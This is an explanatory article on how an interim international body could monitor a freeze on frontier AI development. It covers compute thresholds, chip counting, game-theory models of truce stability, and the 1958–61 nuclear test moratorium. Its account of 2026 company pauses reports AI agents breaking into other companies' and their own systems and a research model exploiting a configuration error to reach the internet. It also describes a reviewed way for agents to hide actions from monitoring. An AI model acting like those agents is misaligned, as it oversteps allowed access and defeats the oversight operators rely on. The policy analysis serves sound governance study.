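# Interim international bodies to monitor an AI capability freeze

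## What a freeze is, and what an interim body would take over

A capability freeze is a halt to work that makes the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. People would keep using existing systems, such as chatbots and coding agents. Supporters usually want a freeze to allow time to find a reliable way to ensure that AI systems that outperform their makers do what the makers intend. Nobody has found one yet, and a company or state that slows down to look for one fears that its rivals will not slow down.

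A freeze is one-sided if one state or group of developers begins it without an agreement with the others. When such a freeze ends, an interim body could take over the monitoring. This international organisation would monitor a truce, a period in which rivals all hold back without a lasting settlement, until a permanent arrangement replaces the body or the limits end.

No government had publicly frozen AI development by late 2026, and no international organisation had the task of monitoring a freeze. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). So far there have been only a few partial pauses by companies and some written proposals,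 two of which come up repeatedly below.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research. The limits would last until building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) no longer looked catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

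The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China strike a verified deal, pause from 2035 and restart in 2040. Superintelligence arrives that year, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the deal. Only the five years from 2035 are a freeze in the sense used here. Before that, the plan is a slowdown in which companies in several countries keep scaling up under supervision. A co-author told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that he wanted the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

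### Training, running, and why monitors count chips

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights. Training is the automated process that sets the weights. In much of training, the model predicts text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the process adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a high score. Running the model, or "inference", means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Under a freeze, developers may run their existing frontier models but not train better ones.

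Companies train and run AI models on the same hardware, specialised processors often called GPUs, which they install by the thousand in data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 of them, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The computation used to train a model is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of FLOP a developer may use to train one model.

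The MIRI draft treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller training runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out two models the public could already download in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they put at about 5 × 10^24.

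Counting chips is an attractive way to monitor a freeze because anyone who wants to reach 10^24 FLOP quickly needs a great many of them. An H100, the Nvidia processor that analysts often use as a unit of account, performs around 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in a real training run. At the lower rate, one H100 would need about 60 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 16 would need about four years, and 100,000 would need under six hours. The chips are also expensive, specialised and made by only a few suppliers, which makes them much easier to find than an idea or a file. The draft forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A cluster of exactly 16 could still pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, so the chip limit alone would not prevent every unmonitored run above that threshold.

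Counting chips has two weaknesses. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can be used to train a new model tomorrow, so a monitor has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued through a freeze, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Their draft therefore restricts research too.

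### Stopping oneself and stopping others

A freeze can be self-imposed, where an actor stops only its own work, or imposed, where one actor or coalition makes others stop by controlling supplies or threatening them. The difference matters a lot to whoever takes over.

An actor that imposes a freeze on itself makes a promise but grants few access rights. It asked nobody's permission to stop and had no reason to let inspectors in, so the evidence that it stopped consists mostly of its own records. Its rivals have promised nothing. An interim body would therefore begin with one volunteer and would have to persuade the others to accept inspection just as the volunteer was losing patience, which may happen soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without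 enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. These estimates are guesses about a fast-moving race, based on a public comparison of models from 2025, but they give the order of magnitude.

An imposed freeze leaves an interim body more to take over. The coalition behind the freeze may have export records, a map of data centres and inspectors already inside some of them. The inspected party resents these arrangements because it accepted them under pressure, and a change of monitor gives it a natural occasion to demand new terms. How much the coalition can hand over also depends on how it applied that pressure. A coalition that cut off the supply of chips knows what it sold but may have no right to enter any buildings.

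The coalition may also never have stopped its own work, because an imposed freeze binds only its targets. A truce binds everyone, so an interim body would have to ask the strongest party to open data centres that nobody has inspected before. If that party refused, the international body would be enforcing one side's advantage.

No one has yet imposed a freeze on AI. The closest written plan is in the MIRI draft treaty, under which states that stay outside would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and then, if they are found to be working towards superintelligence, action to disrupt the work. Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for hidden chips and would probably hesitate to give an international staff files that reveal how they found the chips.

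### The company pauses of July to September 2026

The nearest real cases are self-imposed, and they fall well short of a capability freeze. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on and brought it back under tighter restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's public account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. *Pacing our model development*, in the company's policy newsletter, added that this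 was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The large run restarted on 28 August after new security requirements came into force, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports where the computing power went. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total shrank by only about 2 per cent. They cover one week at one company, and OpenAI broke no promise, since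 it had never offered to cut its overall use. But researchers moved most of the idle chips to other models within days, and a freeze that names particular models would encourage the same shift on a larger scale.

Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some work after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties, briefly stopped its own, and halted higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review. The company planned an independent review of the incidents, but not of the pause, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic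 distinguished pacing within one company from pacing across the field, which it wrote needs coordination between government and industry and "should be legible and verifiable".

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Training resumed on 1 October, and the company disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models. That implies a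 start on 20 September, five days before the public heard of it.

No published account of these cases describes an outsider checking that training had stopped. Before the October restart, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, fixed what they found and decided that the result was good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did examine OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review earlier in 2026. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified this.

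Such an arrangement may be adequate for a company that wants to repair its security and carry on, but it is close to useless to a rival deciding whether to hold back as well. The rival would learn of a pause late and of the restart three weeks after the fact, and would have only the company's word for what happened in between.

### Five jobs for the successor

An interim body would have to supply what the company pauses lacked. Its first job would be to establish a baseline: how many chips each party has and where they are, which frontier models exist, and which training runs are unfinished. Unfinished runs deserve as much attention as completed models because their owners can resume them at short notice. The body would have to collect most of this information from scratch if the freeze was self-imposed, but if a coalition imposed it, the body could start from the coalition's files, provided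 the coalition released them and the other side accepted them as accurate.

The interim body then has to monitor the freeze. The easier part is inspecting declared sites, which are data centres whose owners have reported their chips to the monitors and opened the buildings to inspection. The harder part is looking for undeclared sites and for research that needs few chips. A handover, in which monitoring, records and access rights pass from one monitor to the next, adds another risk. If the old inspectors leave before the new ones are allowed in, there is a monitoring gap, when nobody has full access, and it may be impossible to reconstruct later what happened during it.

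Judging the evidence is separate work, and verification consists of both. Under a rule against training Astra-class models, OpenAI's shift of GPUs to other models during that week in August was compliance. But a rule against making frontier systems more capable would have required somebody to look at the new experiments and decide what they were for. The two sides of a truce would probably have wanted different people to decide.

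The body must also trigger a response. It would have no army or chip factories, so a finding is useful only if it reaches governments that can act on it before a breakout succeeds. A breakout is a secret or open return to forbidden development, meant to gain a decisive lead. The time available to report and respond to one shrinks as followers catch up with the party that froze first.

Finally, the body has to end its mandate or pass it on, so it needs relaxation conditions, which are stated events or findings that loosen or end the limits. OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence, which no rival could have checked. Scher and colleagues suggest several public conditions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving AI control problems and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open to debate, and these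 would be hard to settle because a state that wanted to resume would decide that a consensus existed sooner than a state that did not. A fixed date, such as Plan A's 2040, would be easy to check, but it could arrive before the safety research is ready.

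## Why a truce weakens when a one-sided freeze ends

An interim body could do all five jobs well and still fail, because a truce lasts only while each side prefers it to racing. A one-sided freeze weakens that preference, because the side that stopped loses more of its lead the longer its rival continues. If the body takes over late, that lead will be smaller and there will be less time to react to cheating.

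*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure each month, however much safer its own systems become. So both countries race, and both put less effort into safety than they would if they decided together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

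That explains the pressure to restart but not when a restart would happen. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, addresses the timing in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint that appeared in November. Gan asks how long two rivals could keep up a verified pause before the monitoring cost more than the pause was worth to them. The preprint's new contribution is to link the time available to respond to cheating with the cost of deterring it. The numbers describe a scenario, and Gan warns that they are not estimates of what any country can do.

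### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

In Gan's model, if a leader who is six months ahead stops work, the rival (the "follower") takes more than six months to catch up. This is because the follower has been relying partly on what Gan calls diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered, for instance by training its models on the leader's outputs. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it slows down as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy.

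Let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own research speed, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is near zero, the follower copies almost nothing, and the catch-up time roughly equals the lead. If u is about 3.9, diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, and catching up takes twice as long as the lead. Under this formula, a follower six months behind at the higher ratio closes about 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest.

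The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post of August 2026. It put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan fits a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as models improve, to these two figures. In the fitted version, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 per cent of the gap a month. Nobody has measured either percentage. Gan derives them from the forecasters' two guesses and the model's other assumptions. MIRI's guess for a pause by the United States alone was about six months, half as long, and the difference matters a great deal.

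### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

Gan then asks when two such rivals would keep a mutual pause. He gives each country the same four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not answer | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

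These payoffs assume that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out unanswered and takes it all. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0.

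Monitoring helps by giving the rival a chance to respond to a breakout before it succeeds. Gan measures the intensity of monitoring, m, as the average number of findings a month, where a finding means that inspectors would uncover a secret programme. The response window, w, is the number of months left to respond before the breakout succeeds. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If a finding arrives in time, the rival restarts, and the cheater gets a race worth 1.0 instead of a victory worth 3.2.

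A country tempted to cheat compares that gamble with the 2.5 it gets by complying. Cheating is no better than complying when e^(−mw) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, where 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better the truce is than a race. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ 0.383/w.

There is also a most that the parties will pay. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, and a country that gains 1.5 from the truce will not spend more than 1.5 on inspecting it. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both limits:

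0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556

With a 12-month window, the lower limit is 0.0319, well below the upper limit. The two limits meet at 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout is a greater burden than the truce is worth to either side.

The arrangement also depends on the rival restarting when it learns of the cheating. With these payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

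### Why the window shrinks even if everyone complies

During a mutual pause, neither side advances, so the capability gap stays the same, but new chips keep arriving. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year because of diminishing returns. A country that breaks out in the second year of a truce therefore covers the same gap much faster than one that breaks out on the first day.

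| Months into a mutual pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of the truce after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the truce is worth 0.70 after monitoring costs, less than the 1.0 each country would get by racing. Inspectors could still deter a breakout then, but both countries would refuse to pay for them. Cooperation works only until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Anyone who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change between month 0 and month 24.

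How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, close enough to the end of Gan's planned 36-month pause that a later breakout would not have time to succeed. If they cost twice as much, cooperation fails from the start. The growth rate of computing power matters about as much. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

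An agreement could also last longer if it required both sides to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after the truce by about a third. Applied to the assumed 10 per cent risk, the cut raises the value of the truce from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

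A cap on new chips would go further. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a truce that held computing power constant would keep it from shrinking. The AI Futures Project also worries about chips that build up unused during an agreement. It calls them "dry tinder" because they could fuel a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved.

### The deadline for a handover

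In the agreement Gan models, both countries stop on the same day. An agreement that followed a one-sided freeze would start later and from a worse position, because the follower would have kept advancing while the leader was frozen. The paper doesn't cover this case, so the arithmetic below applies its equations to it, with the payoffs and the cost of monitoring held fixed.

A leader that stops alone has 12 months before the follower draws level, so after t months its remaining lead is 12 − t months. Cooperation needs a lead of at least 6.89 months, so whatever replaces the freeze must be working, with inspectors already able to detect violations, before about month 5 (12 − 6.89 ≈ 5.1). A treaty signed in month 4 is too late if inspectors can't enter the data centres until month 7 and the follower keeps training in the meantime.

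Barely meeting the deadline achieves very little, because the window keeps shrinking as computing power grows. Solving Gan's equation for the follower from a later starting point gives a supportable truce of about a year if the handover comes at month 2, about eight months if it comes at month 3, and about four and a half months if it comes at month 4. Each month of delay shortens the truce by three to four months.

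If the truce takes over from the one-sided freeze in month 3, the pause lasts 11 months in total, three of freeze and eight of truce. That is slightly less than the leader could have managed alone before losing its lead, though it would end the truce with a lead of about seven months instead of none. If the purpose was to gain years for safety research, a handover in month 3 does not achieve it under these assumptions.

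Better terms would move the deadline, though not by as much as they lengthen a truce that starts even.

| Terms | Critical catch-up time (months) | Mutual pause lasts until month | Latest handover after a self-imposed freeze (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.89 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never works | never works |
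| Both sides do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

The last column is 12 months minus the second column. In the main example, a response to a breakout takes effect immediately. No real government could act that fast, so the true deadline would be earlier.

The leader could also prepare before it stops. Gan calculates that halving diffusion, for example with better security around algorithms, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its hardware, lengthens it to 13.3. The first change would move the latest handover to about month 8, and the second to about month 6.4. On these numbers, a developer planning a one-sided freeze would benefit from securing its research first.

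An imposed freeze leaves more time because the follower has already stopped, so only growth in computing power shrinks the window. If the leader stopped on the same day, the window would still be 8.61 months at a handover in month 12, and the truce could be supported for almost seven more months. If the leader kept going, its lead would have grown by then, and the successor's difficulty would be persuading it to stop at all.

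In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts that to 29 per cent, and a 12-month pause by both countries cuts it to 27 per cent, so the follower's participation adds almost nothing in the first year. Longer joint pauses cut the risk much further, to 7 per cent at 24 months and 2.3 per cent at 36, and no leader could pause that long alone without losing its lead. A handover therefore loses most of its value if it fails to extend the freeze past the first year.

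Those percentages are based on the assumption that the first country to finish the transition to AI that outperforms top human experts also ends the danger from the other's systems, perhaps by using its own defensively. If it does not, the 24-month figure rises from 7 to 79 per cent.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Deterrence in this model gives less protection than a defence ministry would want. At the minimum monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, inspectors find a breakout within the 12-month response window only 32 per cent of the time (1 − e^(−0.383)), so a government that breaks out anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Inspectors take about 31 months on average to find a breakout. The threat still works because a roughly one-in-three chance of falling from 3.2 to 1.0 is just enough to make a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying.

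A country relying on this would be trusting its estimate of what the rival wants. If the rival's leaders value control at 5 instead of 4, or like taking risks, the inspectors probably won't detect it.

A cautious party might ask for a stricter standard, such as monitoring that leaves a breakout only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. That requires ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month even at the start of a mutual pause, nearly three and a half times the 0.0556 that the parties would pay for. Monitoring would have to cost about 70 per cent less than Gan assumes for the parties to afford this standard. After a handover at month 3, with nine months left, the standard would require 0.26 findings a month. The cost of inspection therefore largely determines whether a truce is worth trusting, and an interim body should probably spend much of its early budget on making inspection cheaper.

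### How much weight the dates can bear

The payoffs rest on very little evidence, and Gan acknowledges that he chose the values for survival and control with nothing to guide him. The dates are sensitive to these values. If the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the truce and more reason to cheat, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it ends at month 2.9.

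Cooperation lasts for much less time when Gan replaces the assumed risks with the ones his own simulations produce. If a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Racing becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a full-speed transition carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat is credible at once, but the truce is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on assumed risks that are low enough for the threat to be credible but high enough for governments to think a truce is worth paying inspectors to monitor.

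The 12-month catch-up time deserves the same suspicion, because it is long only when the follower depends heavily on copying. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, it would catch up in 7.6 months, and a handover would have to happen within the first three weeks. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need six months, the same as MIRI's estimate, and cooperation would never be possible at Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring. If that follower also had the leader's computing power, it would need only 4.4 months, though a truce could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

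Gan derives only the follower's window. If the leader cheats, he simply assumes the other side has 12 months to respond. If the leader's growing stock of chips shortens this window as well, and if a lead worth 12 more months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the truce ends at month 12.4. An interim body would have to watch the strongest party at least as closely as the one catching up, though a leader that volunteered to stop would probably disagree.

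In the main example, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the frozen leader. Once in front, though, the follower has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Gan finds that if the leader stayed frozen for the full 36 months, the follower would overtake it but still lose, because the leader would restart and finish the transition first, at month 39.6. The time the follower takes to pass the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it for an attack. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about military uses of AI that Gan does not examine in the model.

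Gan's model makes other simplifications that are hard to correct for. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that letting them in costs money but reveals no secrets. It also assumes that the two governments decide only once, whereas renewing the truce repeatedly might make it sturdier than Gan's figures suggest. Even when monitoring is affordable and every other condition for a truce holds, both sides may still race. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that if each side expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping.

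The direction of the result holds despite these objections. Gan varies how closely matched the rivals are, what they stand to win and how the leader's window behaves, and in every case that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years. The calendar dates are much less certain, and "month 5" is best read as "within a few months, if the forecasters are right about the lead".

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

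Gan's payoffs create a temptation to cheat by making a successful breakout worth more than a truce. Several writers reject that assumption. In the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that a country which builds superintelligence alone could still lose control of it, so even an unanswered breakout may not be worth more than a truce. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, a country that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). For a leader who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent.

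The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which both players prefer restraint if each expects it from the other. Inspectors would still have a role, mostly to reassure each government that the other had stopped, but punishment would matter much less.

The same switch can happen in Gan's model, where a lone breakout carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments put that risk at 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, a breakout would be worth 2.5, the same as the truce, and no monitoring would be needed to deter it. Serious people disagree about this risk by far more than those 14 percentage points.

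*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) gives the most systematic account of when a moratorium serves a state's own interest. It models a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide once whether to pause or race. A state that races speeds up but, if it wins, has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. The central variable is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Both states suffer this harm, whichever one causes it.

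Four situations can result. If the expected harm from a catastrophe is low enough, both states race. If it is very high, both pause even without a promise from the other. Between those levels, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. The fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, resembles a self-imposed freeze: a frontrunner confident of winning pauses to avoid catastrophe, while a laggard with little to lose races to overtake it.

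Their formulas also show how such a freeze could end. Suppose both states think losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the loser of the race gets nothing, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Under these assumptions, a frontrunner with a 90 per cent chance of winning pauses even though the laggard races. If its chance drops below about 85 per cent, it starts racing again, and the laggard still has no interest in a joint pause. A mutual pause becomes stable only when the frontrunner's chance is under about 58 per cent, and mutual racing is stable there too. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, not a shift in the odds over time, so this is a rough use of their work, but it suggests that a one-sided freeze could collapse well before the two sides were ready for a truce.

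Roussel and colleagues' argument also implies the opposite of Gan's about timing. Gan considers an even match the worst case, because a side that breaks out takes the lead at once. Roussel and colleagues think an even match makes the laggard more willing to stop, since it no longer needs to gamble to have a chance. Both effects are probably real, so a body set up late, once the two sides are evenly matched, might find the laggard easier to recruit but much harder to deter.

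In the moratorium paper, the stability of a pause also depends on what the rivals stand to win or lose. With the values above, a mutual pause between equal rivals becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to roughly 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, or if the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires doubles. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would therefore help to stabilise a pause, as inspectors would. At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly conclude in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although countries may still race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General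 Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a related model to risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also support cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived risk is rising. They point to open letters from scientists, polls in which most Americans say AI threatens humanity, and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. This is the weakest part of their case, because concern can grow while the perceived prize grows faster, and polls of Americans don't show how Chinese leaders weigh the two. President Trump's agreement with Xi to share information on AI dangers suggests he took some of the risk seriously, yet he did not conclude that he should slow down.

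*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that leaders who most expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should worry most about a race to build it, because such a race would risk war between great powers as well as loss of control. The paper concludes that the contest is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, and that cooperation is the sounder strategy. But a rival that expects the same advantage and doubts the danger of losing control would conclude that it should race. An interim body cannot know in advance which kind of rival it is inspecting, so it would have to plan for one that would cheat if it could.

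## One-sided nuclear test moratoria and what followed them

Theoretical models can show when a truce should hold, but nuclear testing provides the best evidence of how governments behave during one. Weapon designers rely on test explosions somewhat as AI developers rely on training runs, and nuclear powers have stopped testing without a treaty requiring it in three periods since 1958. One of these moratoria was followed by the heaviest testing in history, and another by the creation of a monitoring organisation that still operates today.

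### The moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union made the first offer on 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a very large series of tests. It announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. The Americans were about to start their own series, and President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But the public was frightened of radioactive fallout, and he needed a better answer. He proposed that scientists from both sides first work out whether anyone could police a ban.

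This Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban treaty, the experts had data from only one deep underground explosion, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, but a deep underground test sends out only seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake.

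The Soviet delegation thought 100 to 110 monitoring posts would be enough. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference agreed on a British compromise of roughly 170 posts, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. It left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

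The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. All three powers tested as much as they could before then. A week into the talks, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing.

The moratorium that followed had no inspectorate. Nobody built the 170 posts, so each side relied on its own instruments and intelligence services. The prospects for an inspectorate got worse as the talks went on. In January 1959 the Americans reported new test data suggesting that earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size were perhaps 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. An Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable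 from a five-kiloton explosion, but according to Richards and Zavales the true number turned out to be about zero.

American scientists then worked out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a trick called decoupling, might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. When they presented the theory in Geneva, the Soviet side asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to cheat.

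By 1961 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The United States wanted 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that American officials also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, which was what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

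In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests*, a news report in Papers Past. On 29 December Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that the American pledge would lapse in two days. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing but would give notice first, and its laboratories would continue weapons research. For the next 20 months the halt rested on the Soviet promise and the American commitment to give notice.

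France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded its first nuclear bomb in Algeria in February 1960. Soviet negotiators later accused the Americans of dragging out the talks so that France could do research for NATO. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, which ended hopes of an agreement at that month's summit.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It blamed French tests and the Berlin crisis. The first explosion came on 1 September, in a series that included the largest bomb ever detonated. Such a series takes more than a few days to prepare, and an American panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

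The United States was not ready to resume testing. Its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence learned of the Soviet announcement before the broadcast, but this gave the White House only enough time to draft a reply. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, a small one, took place ten days later. American tests in the atmosphere resumed only in April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones, partly because Kennedy delayed them for political reasons. In Gan's model of an AI truce, the response window shrinks by the time a country needs to restart, and this episode suggests that the country that observes a truce most scrupulously may take the longest to restart.

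### The treaty that left out the hard part

The nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year. Those tests and the Cuban missile crisis led them to resume negotiations, and they nearly settled their dispute over inspections. Kennedy lowered his demand to between eight and ten inspections a year and was privately willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

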